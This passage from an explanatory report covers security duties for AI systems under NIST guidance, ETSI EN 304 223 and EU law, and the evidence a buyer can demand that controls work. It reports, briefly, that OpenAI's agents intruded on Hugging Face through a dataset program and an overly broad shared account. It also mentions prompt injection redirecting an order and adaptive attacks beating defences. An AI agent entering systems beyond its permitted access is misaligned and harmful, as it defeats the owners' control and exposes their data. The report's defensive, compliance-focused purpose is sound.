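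The shop does not have to wait for them. NIST expects the controls for AI systems to be largely similar to those for other software, and assessors can test them with NIST's existing procedures. A reviewer can already ask for test results for the gateway's accounts and the code worker's role.

The overlays are optional for private companies, but a contract can require a company to follow the underlying catalogue, SP 800-53. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes that federal contractors have to implement it. The article also describes a draft NIST guide to AI data centres, SP 800-239, which divides responsibility among the operator, its tenants and the owners of the models. The shop could use that division to ask who patches the graphics hardware that runs its sorting model.

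NIST is also revising its incident guidance. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants and lists an update of the agency's incident-response guide, SP 800-61, as future work. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that one part may cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and another misuse and malfunction. Participants warned that automated attacks may move faster than people can respond, as happened at Hugging Face. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents, open for comment until 18 December.

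### ETSI EN 304 223

A buyer who wants a finished standard can use the European standard ETSI EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. It was developed from a UK government code of practice. Its 13 principles cover a system from design to disposal and include tracking assets, securing the supply chain, testing, issuing security updates and monitoring behaviour.

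The standard assigns its requirements to roles such as developer and system operator, which makes it easier to see who must produce the evidence. The shop is both the developer and the system operator of its assistant, but only the operator of the gateway it installed. Like NIST's documents, the standard binds a company only if a contract or a law refers to it.

### Duties under European law

Two EU laws, the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, impose duties directly related to intrusions. A voluntary code of practice adds detail to one part of the AI Act.

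| Rule | Who it binds | Main security duty | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Make the system resist outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Test the model against attack, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure | Since 2 August 2025 |
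| Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Model providers that signed it | State which attackers their security must withstand, including outside criminals and insiders | Published July 2025 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Report exploited flaws and severe incidents | Since 11 September 2026 |

The 2026 Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so the dates for Article 15 are later than those in the original Act. Article 15 lists several attacks that a provider must address where appropriate, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. It does not name prompt injection, but the general duty covers an attacker who uses it to redirect an order, because that alters the system's use.

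Article 55 applies only to the most capable models, those that pose systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers that signed the code's safety and security chapter agreed to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, such as theft of its weights, within five days of learning about it.

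The Cyber Resilience Act has shorter deadlines. If a company that sells a gateway in the EU learns at 9:00 on Monday that attackers are exploiting a flaw in the product, the company must send the authorities an early warning by 9:00 on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 9:00 on Thursday. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. It must also inform affected users. For a severe incident that affects the product's security, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due a month after the fuller notification.

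This duty applies only once the manufacturer knows of an attack, so it would not have required anyone to announce a flaw like the one in OpenCode, which researchers found and the developer fixed without an advisory. Most of the Act's other duties begin on 11 December 2027, when manufacturers will have to publish information about the flaws they fix and keep a list of the components in their products.

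None of these rules would require the shop to secure its support assistant. Answering questions about late parcels is not a high-risk use under the AI Act, and the shop neither develops leading models nor sells the assistant. Data protection law still requires the shop to protect its customers' personal data. Beyond that, it relies on its own judgement and on what it can get from its suppliers, some of which are bound by these rules.

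### Evidence that a control works

Most of the documents above ask whether an organisation has a control. A reviewer also needs to know whether the control works, and five kinds of evidence can show this fairly directly:

| Evidence | Weaker substitute often offered |
|---|---|
| A component inventory that someone has checked against the network | An architecture diagram or a completed questionnaire |
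| A permission test on live accounts | An access policy or a screenshot of a role's settings |
| Results from attackers who adapt | A score on a fixed list of attacks |
| Patch times for exposed components | A patching policy or an average |
| A timed recovery exercise | A written plan or a discussion exercise |

Someone who did not write the inventory should check it by scanning the network and reading the cloud bill. If the shop lists 14 components and the scan finds 17, the reviewer should ask what the other three are, who owns them and how long they have been running. A supplier's own component list is useful but may be incomplete. The Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to list at least their top-level dependencies, so a list that meets only this minimum could omit a library such as Starlette if it was included only because another library depends on it.

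A permission test uses the real account to attempt something that account should not be able to do. For example, an engineer could use the code worker's role to try to open a harmless file placed in the payroll folder. A screenshot of the role's settings may not show that the role can take on a second role with broader permissions. The test has to use live accounts because a copy of the system may have different permissions, but it should access only test records.

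At a large supplier, the reviewer should choose which accounts to check, because the supplier could leave out those with excessive permissions. If 20 of 400 accounts have excessive permissions, a random sample of 20 has about a 65% chance of including at least one of them.

For prompt injection, the reviewer should ask how often attacks succeeded, per attempt and per campaign, and what the testers knew about the defences. Nasr and colleagues found that defences that stop fixed attacks often fail against attackers who adapt, so a good score on a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that a system is secure.

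Patch time should run from the vendor's advisory until the last exposed copy is fixed or taken off the network. The reviewer should ask for the slowest case as well as the average or median, because both can hide a long exposure. If an organization fixes nine flaws in 2 days each and a tenth in 90, the average is 10.8 days and the median is 2, even though one component was open to attack for three months. Federal agencies now have deadlines as short as three days under BOD 26-04, which a private buyer can use for comparison.

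In a recovery exercise, the engineers rebuild the gateway, replace every key it held and restore the retrieval store from a backup while somebody times them. A discussion exercise, in which staff talk through an imaginary attack, costs less and can reveal that nobody knows who is allowed to switch off the assistant, but it will not reveal that the backup is unreadable.

Suppliers may object that detailed results would help an attacker. This concern is fair for unfixed flaws, but a reviewer can read the results under a confidentiality agreement or accept a summary from an independent tester that states the scope, dates and number of failures. If a supplier refuses both, the buyer has only the supplier's word to rely on.

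### What compliance leaves open

Before an intrusion in July 2026, Hugging Face's security documentation described its model platform as certified under SOC 2 Type 2. For this type of report, an independent auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. OpenAI's agents still got in through Hugging Face's dataset program, which handles data for AI, and took advantage of a shared account with overly broad access.

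This does not mean that the auditors made a mistake. SOC 2 reports are usually confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the auditors examined that program or that account. Auditors also test only samples, and a company can change its permissions after the audit. A customer who receives such a report should check which systems and period it covers and which exceptions the auditor recorded.

An organisation can also patch too late even if it meets the deadline. This could have happened to a federal agency that waited until the last permitted day to patch Langflow in April.

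Compliance work still has some security value. A company that has to produce an inventory may find a forgotten machine, and one that has to report exploited flaws within 24 hours needs someone on duty to notice them. The shop can reasonably require a certificate before it starts talking to a supplier. It should also ask for at least the permission test and the slowest patch time before it gives the supplier a credential that can change orders.
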